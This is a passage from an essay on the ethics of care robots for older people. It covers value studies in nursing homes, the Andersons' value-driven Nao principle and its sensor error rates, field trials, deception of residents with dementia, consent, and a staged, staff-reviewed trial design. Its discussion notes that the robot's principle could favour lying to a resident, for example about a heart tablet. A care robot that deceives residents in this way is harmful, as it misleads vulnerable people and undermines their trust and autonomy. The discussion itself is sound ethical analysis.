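In a nursing home, many more people have a stake in what the robot does. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would find residents of a Swiss nursing home, remind them of a therapy session and walk them there. They recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants talked about each of the robot's tasks and chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards. The researchers also held two focus groups, one for staff and one for residents.

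They identified 22 values. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy much less, but this is a poor measure of its importance. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy came up mainly when people discussed a resident who refuses to go to therapy, while safety concerned the whole journey.

Every group thought that such a resident should make the final decision. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One therapist said that the staff always try at least twice, and that it takes a human sense of the situation to know whether two more sentences would help.

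The staff also wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused therapy. Zhong and Schmiedel regard this as a compromise, since the resident's decision stands and the staff can still talk to her. In the Andersons' action matrix for refused medicine, however, notifying the overseer has the worst autonomy score of the six actions. Missing therapy in a nursing home is different from missing a dose alone at home, but the score also depends on who is asked. A resident might well agree with the Andersons. One resident wanted whatever he told the robot to stay confidential, and the researchers warn that residents could feel that the staff are watching them through the robot.

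The groups disagreed more about how residents should return from therapy. Some residents wanted to go back to their rooms alone. A caregiver replied that some of them cannot judge the danger, that staff may then be unable to find them, and that safety comes first. Residents also disagreed with one another about how the robot should enter. One was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission.

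Five residents of one home cannot represent residents in general. The three in the focus group had a member of the care staff with them, which may have made it harder for them to criticise the staff's wishes.

Zhong and Schmiedel also summarise a study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about two dilemmas similar to those in the simulations. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older adult who ignores reminders to take medicine, but disagreed about filming someone in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming at once, while the caregivers considered observation part of their duty.

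### The same concern with different meanings

A larger study, *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), compared caregivers in the United States with caregivers in Mexico and Chile. It used an online platform to recruit 298 people with professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, 152 of them in the United States. Each participant watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk, then rated them and answered open questions. None of these robots gives reminders or keeps anyone company, so the study bears only indirectly on the medication dilemma.

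Both groups rated the robots highly, with every robot averaging between 5.8 and 6.5 on a seven-point scale of ethical judgement. On the five measures the researchers tested, the difference between the groups explained at most 5% of the variation. The clearest contrast was that participants in Mexico and Chile had more favourable attitudes but were less likely to intend to use the robots, which Londoño and colleagues connect with cost and unequal access to technology.

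The written answers show differences that don't appear in the ratings. When participants wrote about fairness, those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant who could afford a robot, while those in the United States tended to mean biased algorithms. Participants also used the same value to argue for and against robots. For example, some thought a machine could protect a patient's dignity by sparing her the embarrassment of being lifted by another person, while others thought it would take away some of her dignity.

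It is hard to get a principle from a list of shared values, because two designers could both include a duty of dignity and then score the same lift +1 and −1. The study's participants rejected robots that treat everyone alike, and they were especially worried about psychiatric patients and children, who might not understand what the robot was doing. The study did not recruit patients as a group, and they might have raised other concerns.

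### Following the user instead of the ethicists

Misselhorn would let the people who live with a robot decide how it weighs their values. She has three objections to the Andersons' early eldercare systems. First, it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and moral decisions have to be justified to the people they affect. Second, the duties of autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence are too coarse, because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being or include dignity and privacy. Third, the finished rules are the same for every patient. The value-driven robot's seven duties partly meet the second objection, though they still include neither dignity nor privacy, and the other two objections apply to the robot in full.

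Her alternative has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people in care to find out which values matter to them.
2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict, such as how often a robot should intervene when someone is not moving.
3. Programmers enable the robot to recognise a user's ranking of the values and act on it.
4. At home, the user chooses between options in the scenarios. The robot builds a profile of her values, applies it to new situations and adjusts it when she comments on its decisions.

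Under Misselhorn's plan, a robot would make fewer intrusive checks on a woman who ranks autonomy high and has little fear of accidents than on a woman who worries about falling. Ethicists could not determine a particular woman's priorities by agreeing among themselves. Misselhorn does not report a working system.

People adapt their wishes to their circumstances. A woman who feels that she is a burden may say that nobody needs to check on her. Misselhorn recognises this problem and recommends that focus groups, with ethicists taking part, discuss values instead of merely recording them. That should improve the list of values in the first step, but it helps less in the fourth, where the woman fills in her profile alone with the robot.

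A robot that learns from her comments may also learn to stop reminding her to take her tablets if she complains every time, even though she got the robot because she forgets them. It would need some way to tell a change in her values from a bad mood.

Misselhorn limits the design to one user who lives at home and has intact mental abilities, which excludes care homes and many people with dementia. If the user later develops dementia, someone must decide whether her old profile still represents her, because she may have ranked privacy above safety when she could still find her own way home.

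A principle drawn from ethicists' verdicts has advantages in such cases because outsiders can examine it before the robot enters anyone's home, and it can protect a woman who would never ask for protection. It is less suited to cases where a competent person wants to live differently from how an ethicist would advise. It is also doubtful that ethicists always agree, since the outside ethicists split evenly on six questions and the philosophers had opposite priorities about a bruise.

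### One principle for all residents

These studies are strong evidence against giving every resident the same duty values, because people in one nursing home disagree about a knock on the door and focus groups in different countries disagree about manners. They are weaker evidence against using the same ten clauses for everyone, because the robot could in theory apply them to values that each resident had helped to set.

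The refused-medicine example shows how hard that would be. Suppose the woman cares most about deciding for herself. Her profile could give the warning the worst possible score for autonomy, −2, but clause 7 would still make the robot interfere. Because "warn" would now have the same values as "notify", the robot might even call the overseer straight away.

The designers could instead change clauses 7 and 10 for her, so that preventing harm no longer justified any loss of autonomy. Then no clause would determine whether the robot should warn her or leave her alone and seek another task. Its choice would depend on how the software handled the missing ranking.

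Changing the harm values does work. If her doctor agreed that missing this tablet would do no harm, every action would score 0 for harm. Seeking a task would then rank first, with clauses 4 and 5 placing it above warning her, and the robot would leave her in peace. But this respects her choice only when it is harmless. For her autonomy to count against a real but minor harm, an ethicist would have to add cases that produce a new clause. That clause would then apply to everyone who shared the principle, including the woman who lies awake worrying.

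A smaller common principle, that a robot should get help for someone in serious danger even against her wishes, has better support. The focus groups broadly accepted it, and Sorell and Draper allow the same exception to autonomy. Designers could make this principle a minimum for everyone and let residents choose the rest, such as how often the robot reminds them and what it reports. They would still have to decide how serious the danger must be, and people could reasonably disagree about a missed blood-pressure tablet, for example. None of these studies collected residents' views on the value-driven robot's response, which is to warn the woman after a single refusal.

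## What changes when the resident and the sensors are real

Nobody can judge whether a robot should warn a woman after a single refusal without first establishing that she refused. In a simulation, the programmer knows because he wrote her behaviour. A physical robot has to infer the refusal from a camera, a microphone and whatever an overseer entered beforehand. A real resident can also argue with the robot, grow bored with it or cover its head.

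### The Nao that ran the principle

The physical version of the value-driven robot is a Nao. Its perceptions come from battery level, motion detection, camera images, the patient's spoken answers and what the overseer has entered about her. A control architecture called Fractal connects these inputs to the principle. It continuously filters the sensor readings to estimate what is happening around the robot, and it passes data between that estimate, the decision software and the movement software. It also supplies a library of ready-made behaviours that the robot can interrupt partway. When the principle selects "remind", a behaviour from the library controls the robot's walking and talking. In slides that Anderson and colleagues presented in April 2017, a layer named Playful connects the principle to NAOqi, the Nao's operating software.

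The robot makes about ten decisions a second, which lets it change course quickly but adds up to about 864,000 decisions a day. If a false reading reached the principle only once in a million decisions, the robot would still rank its actions on false information nearly once a day. The filters are meant to catch such readings, but a filter that waits for several matching readings also delays the response to a real emergency.

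One false reading can also have lasting effects. "Warned" and "ignored warning" are among the ten perceptions, so a mistaken warning becomes part of the next situation. If the woman does not respond positively to it, the robot next notifies the overseer.

The abstract of the 2019 article by Anderson and colleagues describes a real robot "functioning in the domain of eldercare", which could mean a care home or a laboratory. The abstract mentions no residents, period of use or measured outcome. A Nao running the principle shows that the calculation is fast enough and that real sensors can supply the perceptions, but it doesn't show how people in care fare with the robot.

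### A faultless principle with a faulty sensor

Liao and colleagues concede that "in many cases, perceptions are unreliable". They propose a set of rules for resolving contradictory perceptions, which works when two readings conflict. But a single false report of "refused medication" may not contradict any other reading, and the robot would then use it uncorrected to set the duty values.

The effect is easiest to see with invented error rates. Suppose that the principle always picks the right action when the perceptions are right. It warns the woman if she has left her tablet and leaves her in peace if she has taken it. Let *r* be the share of doses she leaves, *m* the share of those that the robot records as taken, and *f* the share of taken doses that it records as refused. Then

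Share of wrong choices = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

If the resident misses one dose in ten and both error rates are 5%, the robot chooses wrongly 5% of the time. Over 1,000 doses, or about eleven months at three doses a day, it wrongly warns her after 45 of the 900 doses she takes, about once a week, and overlooks five of the 100 she misses.

Even with a 5% error rate, 45 of the robot's 140 warnings are false, or about one in three. This proportion rises as the patient becomes more reliable. If she misses only one dose in fifty, 49 of 68 warnings are false.

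Engineers could adjust the detector, and the principle does not specify how. The table shows three settings for the woman who leaves one dose in ten:

| Detector | False warnings | Missed doses overlooked | Total wrong choices | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error in both directions | 45 | 5 | 50 | 32% |
| 1% false refusals, 20% overlooked | 9 | 20 | 29 | 10% |
| Two separate readings, both of which must show a refusal | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2% |

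The detector in the second row, which flags missed doses less readily, makes far fewer mistakes overall but fails to catch four times as many missed doses. That trade-off may be good for a vitamin but terrible for a heart drug. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore weighing harm against autonomy, which the principle was supposed to do.

The third row looks best, but its result holds only if errors in the two readings are independent. If the woman always turns to the window to swallow her tablet, the camera will miss it both times.

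A false warning can harm the resident as well as annoy her. If she has a poor memory and the robot wrongly tells her that she has not taken her tablet, she may take a second one. The principle ranks warning her above leaving her alone because a warning is supposed to reduce harm, but a false warning may be the most harmful action on the list.

False alarms are an even bigger problem with falls, because falls are rare. Suppose a robot checks on a woman once an hour for the 16 hours she is awake each day, and wrongly reports a fall in 1% of checks. It will raise about 58 false alarms in a year when she may fall twice.

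### Situations that no perception describes

A simulated flat contains only what someone put into it, so the robot's perceptions usually match its world. Care homes are more crowded. *Facilitating Resident Interaction Through Robot-Delivered Trivia in Assisted Living Settings* (Power, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of seven quiz sessions in two facilities, led by Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. The researchers had prepared 82 questions and more than 70 accompanying gestures. Each session had between two and 16 residents and up to five members of staff.

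The value-driven robot's perceptions of people all concern a single patient. If nine residents are shouting answers and a tenth is asleep, it is unclear whether the perception "no interaction" is true. A designer could give each resident a separate set of perceptions, but the robot would then need to recognise faces and voices, and someone would have to decide whose refusal takes priority.

Care robots also raise ethical concerns well beyond seven duties. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications and identifies at least 60 broad ethical aspects, most of which concern the person receiving care. For instance, toy-like designs may infantilise people, a facility may give a robot jobs it wasn't designed for, or a resident may come to depend on a machine that then breaks down.

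Leineweber and colleagues counted 60 topics that people had written about, without assessing the quality of the publications, so the figure does not mean that the robot lacks 53 duties. Many of the topics concern staff or the health system, which no robot could weigh at the bedside. Others affect what the robot should do there. For example, a good-natured "Well done!" might please one resident and insult another, and the seven duties would cover the insult only if the ethicist had thought to score it as a harm.

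Leineweber and colleagues also found questions that they could not classify as either a hazard or an opportunity, including conflicts between different groups of people. An ethicist would have to settle such a case before teaching it to GenEth.

### A resident who gets used to the robot

Real people change their behaviour as they learn what a robot does, unlike Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated woman, who walks the same path to the bathroom every time the program runs. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants with dementia. In one of them, seven women aged 79 to 99 used a Nao robot over five days. Their first session lasted an average of seven minutes and ten seconds, and their second three minutes and 23 seconds.

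This is weak evidence of boredom, because there were only seven women and familiarity may have made the second session quicker. But researchers who based a simulated resident on the first session would have expected the robot to get twice as much attention in the second as it did.

Robots can also misunderstand what residents say. A resident may say "over my dead body" as a joke and then swallow the tablet, or say "in a minute" and then either take it or forget. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a companion robot that used a language model. They thought it could provide company but worried about its slow replies and how it took turns in conversation. For a value-driven robot, bad timing could become an ethical error. If it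 stops listening before a slow speaker has answered, it may record "no interaction" or "ignored warning", and either can lead to a call to the overseer.

People may also give in to a robot too readily. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people poured orange juice over a plant because a robot asked them to, or followed a robot the wrong way in an evacuation. They acknowledge that researchers often stage such scenes to exaggerate the effect. They also cite evidence that people comply more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen.

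Both published action matrices give reminding the patient a duty value of 0 for autonomy. That is reasonable for a message on a screen but doubtful for a robot in the room. If a resident takes her medication because the robot is standing over her and she wants it to go away, the reminder has reduced her autonomy, yet the robot will record a success.

### Effects that build up over months

A simulation of one afternoon cannot show whether the woman will still want the robot in a year. Field studies seldom last a year either. Most of those Wang and colleagues reviewed ran for four to twelve weeks, and the longest ran for nine months.

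*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) is an exception. Five women aged 85 to 90, who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, lived at home with RoBoHoN, a small talking robot from the Japanese company Sharp. They tried it for two to five months, went without it for two months and then had it for 18 months. They operated it themselves, with occasional light help from carers or the research team. Standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. However, the women enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of the five wanted to keep it.

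The study had five participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show what effect the robot had. It does show that such women can live with a talking robot for a year and a half, and that their scores on the scales can differ from what they themselves say about whether it did them good. A robot with a duty to maximise good to the patient needs a number for "good", and somebody would have to choose whether to base it on the scores or on what the women say.

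Randomised trials allow firmer conclusions about effects, usually over a shorter time. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two Korean day-care centres. Half attended twelve 50-minute sessions with the PIO robot over six weeks. Their average score for cognitive function rose by 3.9 points from 18.1, while the other group's rose by 0.1 from 18.2. The other group received only its usual care, so the gain might come from ten hours of organised activity rather than from the robot.

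The design of *Engagement and task satisfaction during cognitive stimulation tasks* (Yassuda, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem. Twenty-four care-home residents with cognitive impairment or dementia played the same memory game and music quiz with a robot and with a human research assistant, in a balanced order. Because the activity was the same, a difference in engagement would more plausibly come from who led it.

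The results for companion robots are mixed. The 2026 scoping review describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly more among those with a robot. It also describes a study of Hyodol, another companion robot, in which some groups of users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

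A larger body of trials offers little evidence on the choice between warning and notifying. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) covers 34 randomised trials published between 2015 and 2024. Fourteen involved older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and nine involved children and adolescents with autism. Eleven used PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and voice. PARO cannot remind a woman to take her tablet or report that she missed it, so the trials that used it could not test this choice.

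Nothing in the published descriptions of PIO, RoBoHoN or the robots in the other trials suggests that any of them ranks its actions by an ethical principle. The trials can show whether people benefit from a robot's company or from exercises with it, but not whether a robot that follows a learned principle treats them better than one that gives two fixed reminders.

### The people around the robot

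A simulated robot's task usually ends when it alerts a care worker, but in a care home someone still has to hear the alert, leave another resident and come.

In the field, people also do much of what observers might credit to the robot. A facilitator, such as a caregiver, researcher or student, guided the session or kept it going in 20 of the 22 studies in the dementia review that reported this information. In another study in the review, operators controlled a Pepper robot from behind the scenes.

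Human operators also played a part in a trial of home robots. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports on 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo, all aged 65 or over and living alone, who were randomly assigned to receive a robot or to join a control group. For four weeks, the robot, BOCCO emo, reminded users of daily tasks and carried conversations between them and human operators, family members or both. If a user told the robot that she felt dizzy after taking her tablet, a person could judge what to do, so the trial's results do not carry over to a robot that has to make that judgment itself.

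Some researchers have reduced the human role. The largest study in the dementia review, with 138 participants, left people alone with PARO, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) limited staff help by design in group homes for people with dementia. Both studies are closer to the situation of a woman alone with a medicine robot, although PARO has much less opportunity to act wrongly.

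Others have studied how a robot fits into staff routines. In *Exploring Human Robot Interaction with the Elderly*, Carros, Meurer and colleagues (2020) involved managers and caregivers as well as residents in a ten-week study of a Pepper robot in a care home, and identified both enablers and barriers to using such robots. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, Koh, Carroll and colleagues (2026) worked with people from the facility to plan the use of robotic pets, and evaluated both the plan for introducing the pets and the pets' effects.

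The value of an alert depends on how staff respond to it. Suppose ten residents each receive one false warning a week, and every false warning leads to a call to staff. Staff will get ten pointless calls a week and may start to ignore the robot's calls. If they do, notifying the overseer will prevent less harm, but its score in the action matrix will stay the same until someone changes the decision tree.

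Staff and residents may also object to what the robot reports. Griese had a Nao remind 20 staff and residents of a care facility in Aachen to take their medication, and then play a short game with them. In interviews afterwards, participants cited fun and play in the robot's favour, but also feared spying and job losses. The setting is close to the Andersons', with the same kind of robot and the same task. But a short demonstration cannot show how a resident would respond to repeated reminders over time, or to learning that the robot had told the nurse about an earlier one.

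### What people tell residents about the robot

Whether a robot deceives someone may depend more on its fur, its voice and what the staff say about it than on the action it selects. Among the 26 dementia studies, Wang and colleagues found only seven publications that described how someone first introduced the robot. In four, the person said clearly that it was a robot. In two, the introduction left unclear what it was, and in one, a caregiver introduced it much as she would a human baby.

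Thirteen publications described what facilitators said during the sessions. In eight, facilitators explained the robot truthfully or neutrally. In five, they kept up the illusion that the robot was alive, for example by telling a person with dementia that it loved her. Three studies contained both kinds of remark. None of the 26 publications reported that anyone explained the robot's nature to participants afterwards, though Wang and colleagues note that researchers may have done so without reporting it.

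In one study, a carer got a person with dementia out of bed by saying that the robotic cat was waiting. The value-driven robot's principle could favour saying this as easily as lying about a heart tablet, because under clause 1 a two-point gain in preventing immobility can outweigh any loss of autonomy.

Many carers would approve of the result. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. They cite a proposed order of preference in dementia care, which starts with distraction and redirection and permits outright lies only as a last resort to prevent harm. But they point out that judgements about acceptable deception come mostly from carers and researchers, and rarely from people with dementia.

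The husband can also see how his wife reacts to the lie, and tell her the truth if the lie frightens her. If a robot's fur and breathing movements mislead a resident, they do so in the same way on the resident's good days and bad days.

Even identifying deception is hard. Wang and colleagues mainly use the philosopher John Danaher's definition, under which a robot deceives if its signals create a misleading impression. They contrast this with Sorell and Draper's narrower view that the design must explicitly mislead people into believing the robot is a real person or animal. A woman who tells a mechanical cat about her day, knowing it is a machine, might count as deceived under Danaher's definition but not under Sorell and Draper's. Wang and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not show which design features cause deception.

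A designer who wanted to add a duty not to deceive would therefore struggle to score it. The robot would need a perception such as "she thinks I am alive", which even researchers with video recordings and weeks to study them have difficulty establishing.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which older people in two retirement villages met a robot eight times over four weeks. The robot behaved either emotively or without emotion, so the researchers could look for effects of the emotive behaviour itself.

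### Consent to having the robot at all

The value-driven robot can respect or override a refusal of medicine, but none of its six actions responds to a refusal of the robot itself. Suppose the woman sits still and ignores the robot because she wants it to leave her alone. It would come closer, and if she kept ignoring it, it would warn her and then call the overseer.

The resident might have agreed to all this when the robot arrived, but Berzuk and colleagues doubt that such agreement can be fully informed, for two reasons. First, robots have abilities that their appearance hides. For example, a robot can close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body stays on. Second, even someone who knows how a robot works may be unable to resist its effects, because people respond to faces and lifelike movement from infancy. Berzuk and colleagues compare this to how viewers grow attached to film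 characters they know are fictional.

One reply is that people can consent to an influence they cannot resist, provided that they know roughly what it will be, as when someone buys a ticket to a film that will make them cry. But the audience doesn't have to do anything for the film, whereas a care robot asks the woman to swallow something or to let it report on her. It matters more that she could have refused when the robot asks more of her.

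A robot's physical design can limit a resident's ability to refuse what it brings. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand an object to a person but cannot take it back, which forces the person to keep it. If the value-driven robot's hand worked like that, a resident who refused a tablet it had brought her would still be left holding it, regardless of the action its principle selected.

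People can give better-informed consent to living with a robot after trying it and then doing without it than after only hearing it described. Each woman in the 18-month study had lived with the robot and then without it before the long installation began, whether or not the researchers intended this to inform her consent.

People who can consent most easily are also easier to study, and the evidence is thinnest for those least able to object. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, which appears to describe the same Tokyo trial as Murayama and Takase, required participants to be able to operate the robot and excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments. The dementia studies include people these criteria would exclude, but only 22 of the 164 participants whose severity Wang and colleagues could count had severe dementia.

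### Checking a simulation against a real home

Simulated results would be more useful if researchers based the simulation on measurements from real homes. The simplest measurement is how often the sensors are wrong, which someone could check by counting the tablets left in the dispenser each evening and comparing the count with the robot's record.

Measuring how often a robot overlooks missed doses takes a lot of data. If it overlooks five of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A woman who misses one dose in ten would take eleven months to miss 100, though eleven such residents would together miss that many in a month. Researchers could then add errors to the simulation at the measured rate. De Sanctis and colleagues tested their enforcing software on 750 cases, none of which contained such errors.

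Researchers could also base the simulated resident on observed behaviour. The Hyodol study is a first step, since its researchers used data from the robot to distinguish three types of user by how they engaged with it. A simulation with one resident of each type would already be more realistic than one with a single scripted woman.

Residents' reactions depend on how the robot behaves, so records of a woman who gets two reminders a day do not show what she would do with five. To find out, researchers have to vary the robot's behaviour. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable trial with PARO, *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times*, which randomly assigned Japanese group homes to an hour with the robot either once or three times a week. A similar trial could vary the number of reminders and record how often residents take the tablet, argue or stop answering.

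A trial in stages would limit the harm from mistakes. At first, the robot could record what it would do while a carer handles the medicine as usual. Next, it could propose an action and wait for the carer's approval. It could then act without approval while the carer is in the building, and only later when the resident is alone in the flat. Most of the dementia studies had a facilitator in the room, so they correspond to the supervised stages.

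At each stage, staff could review the robot's logged choices and mark those they find unacceptable. Because the staff did not write the principle, their review would avoid the circularity of the simulations in which designers scored their own robots. If staff reviewed 300 independent choices and objected to none, they could be about 95% confident that they would object to fewer than 1% of future choices. Ten residents with three doses a day would supply 300 choices in ten days. But the choices about one resident's thirty doses would be much alike, so the uncertainty would be greater, and a longer trial with more residents would be better.

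Staff would need more than the log to check the robot's choices, because it records only what the robot perceived. If the robot mistakes a missed dose for a taken one, the log will record that the woman took her tablet and that the robot then looked for another task. A nurse who reads this will approve the choice unless she has also counted the tablets.
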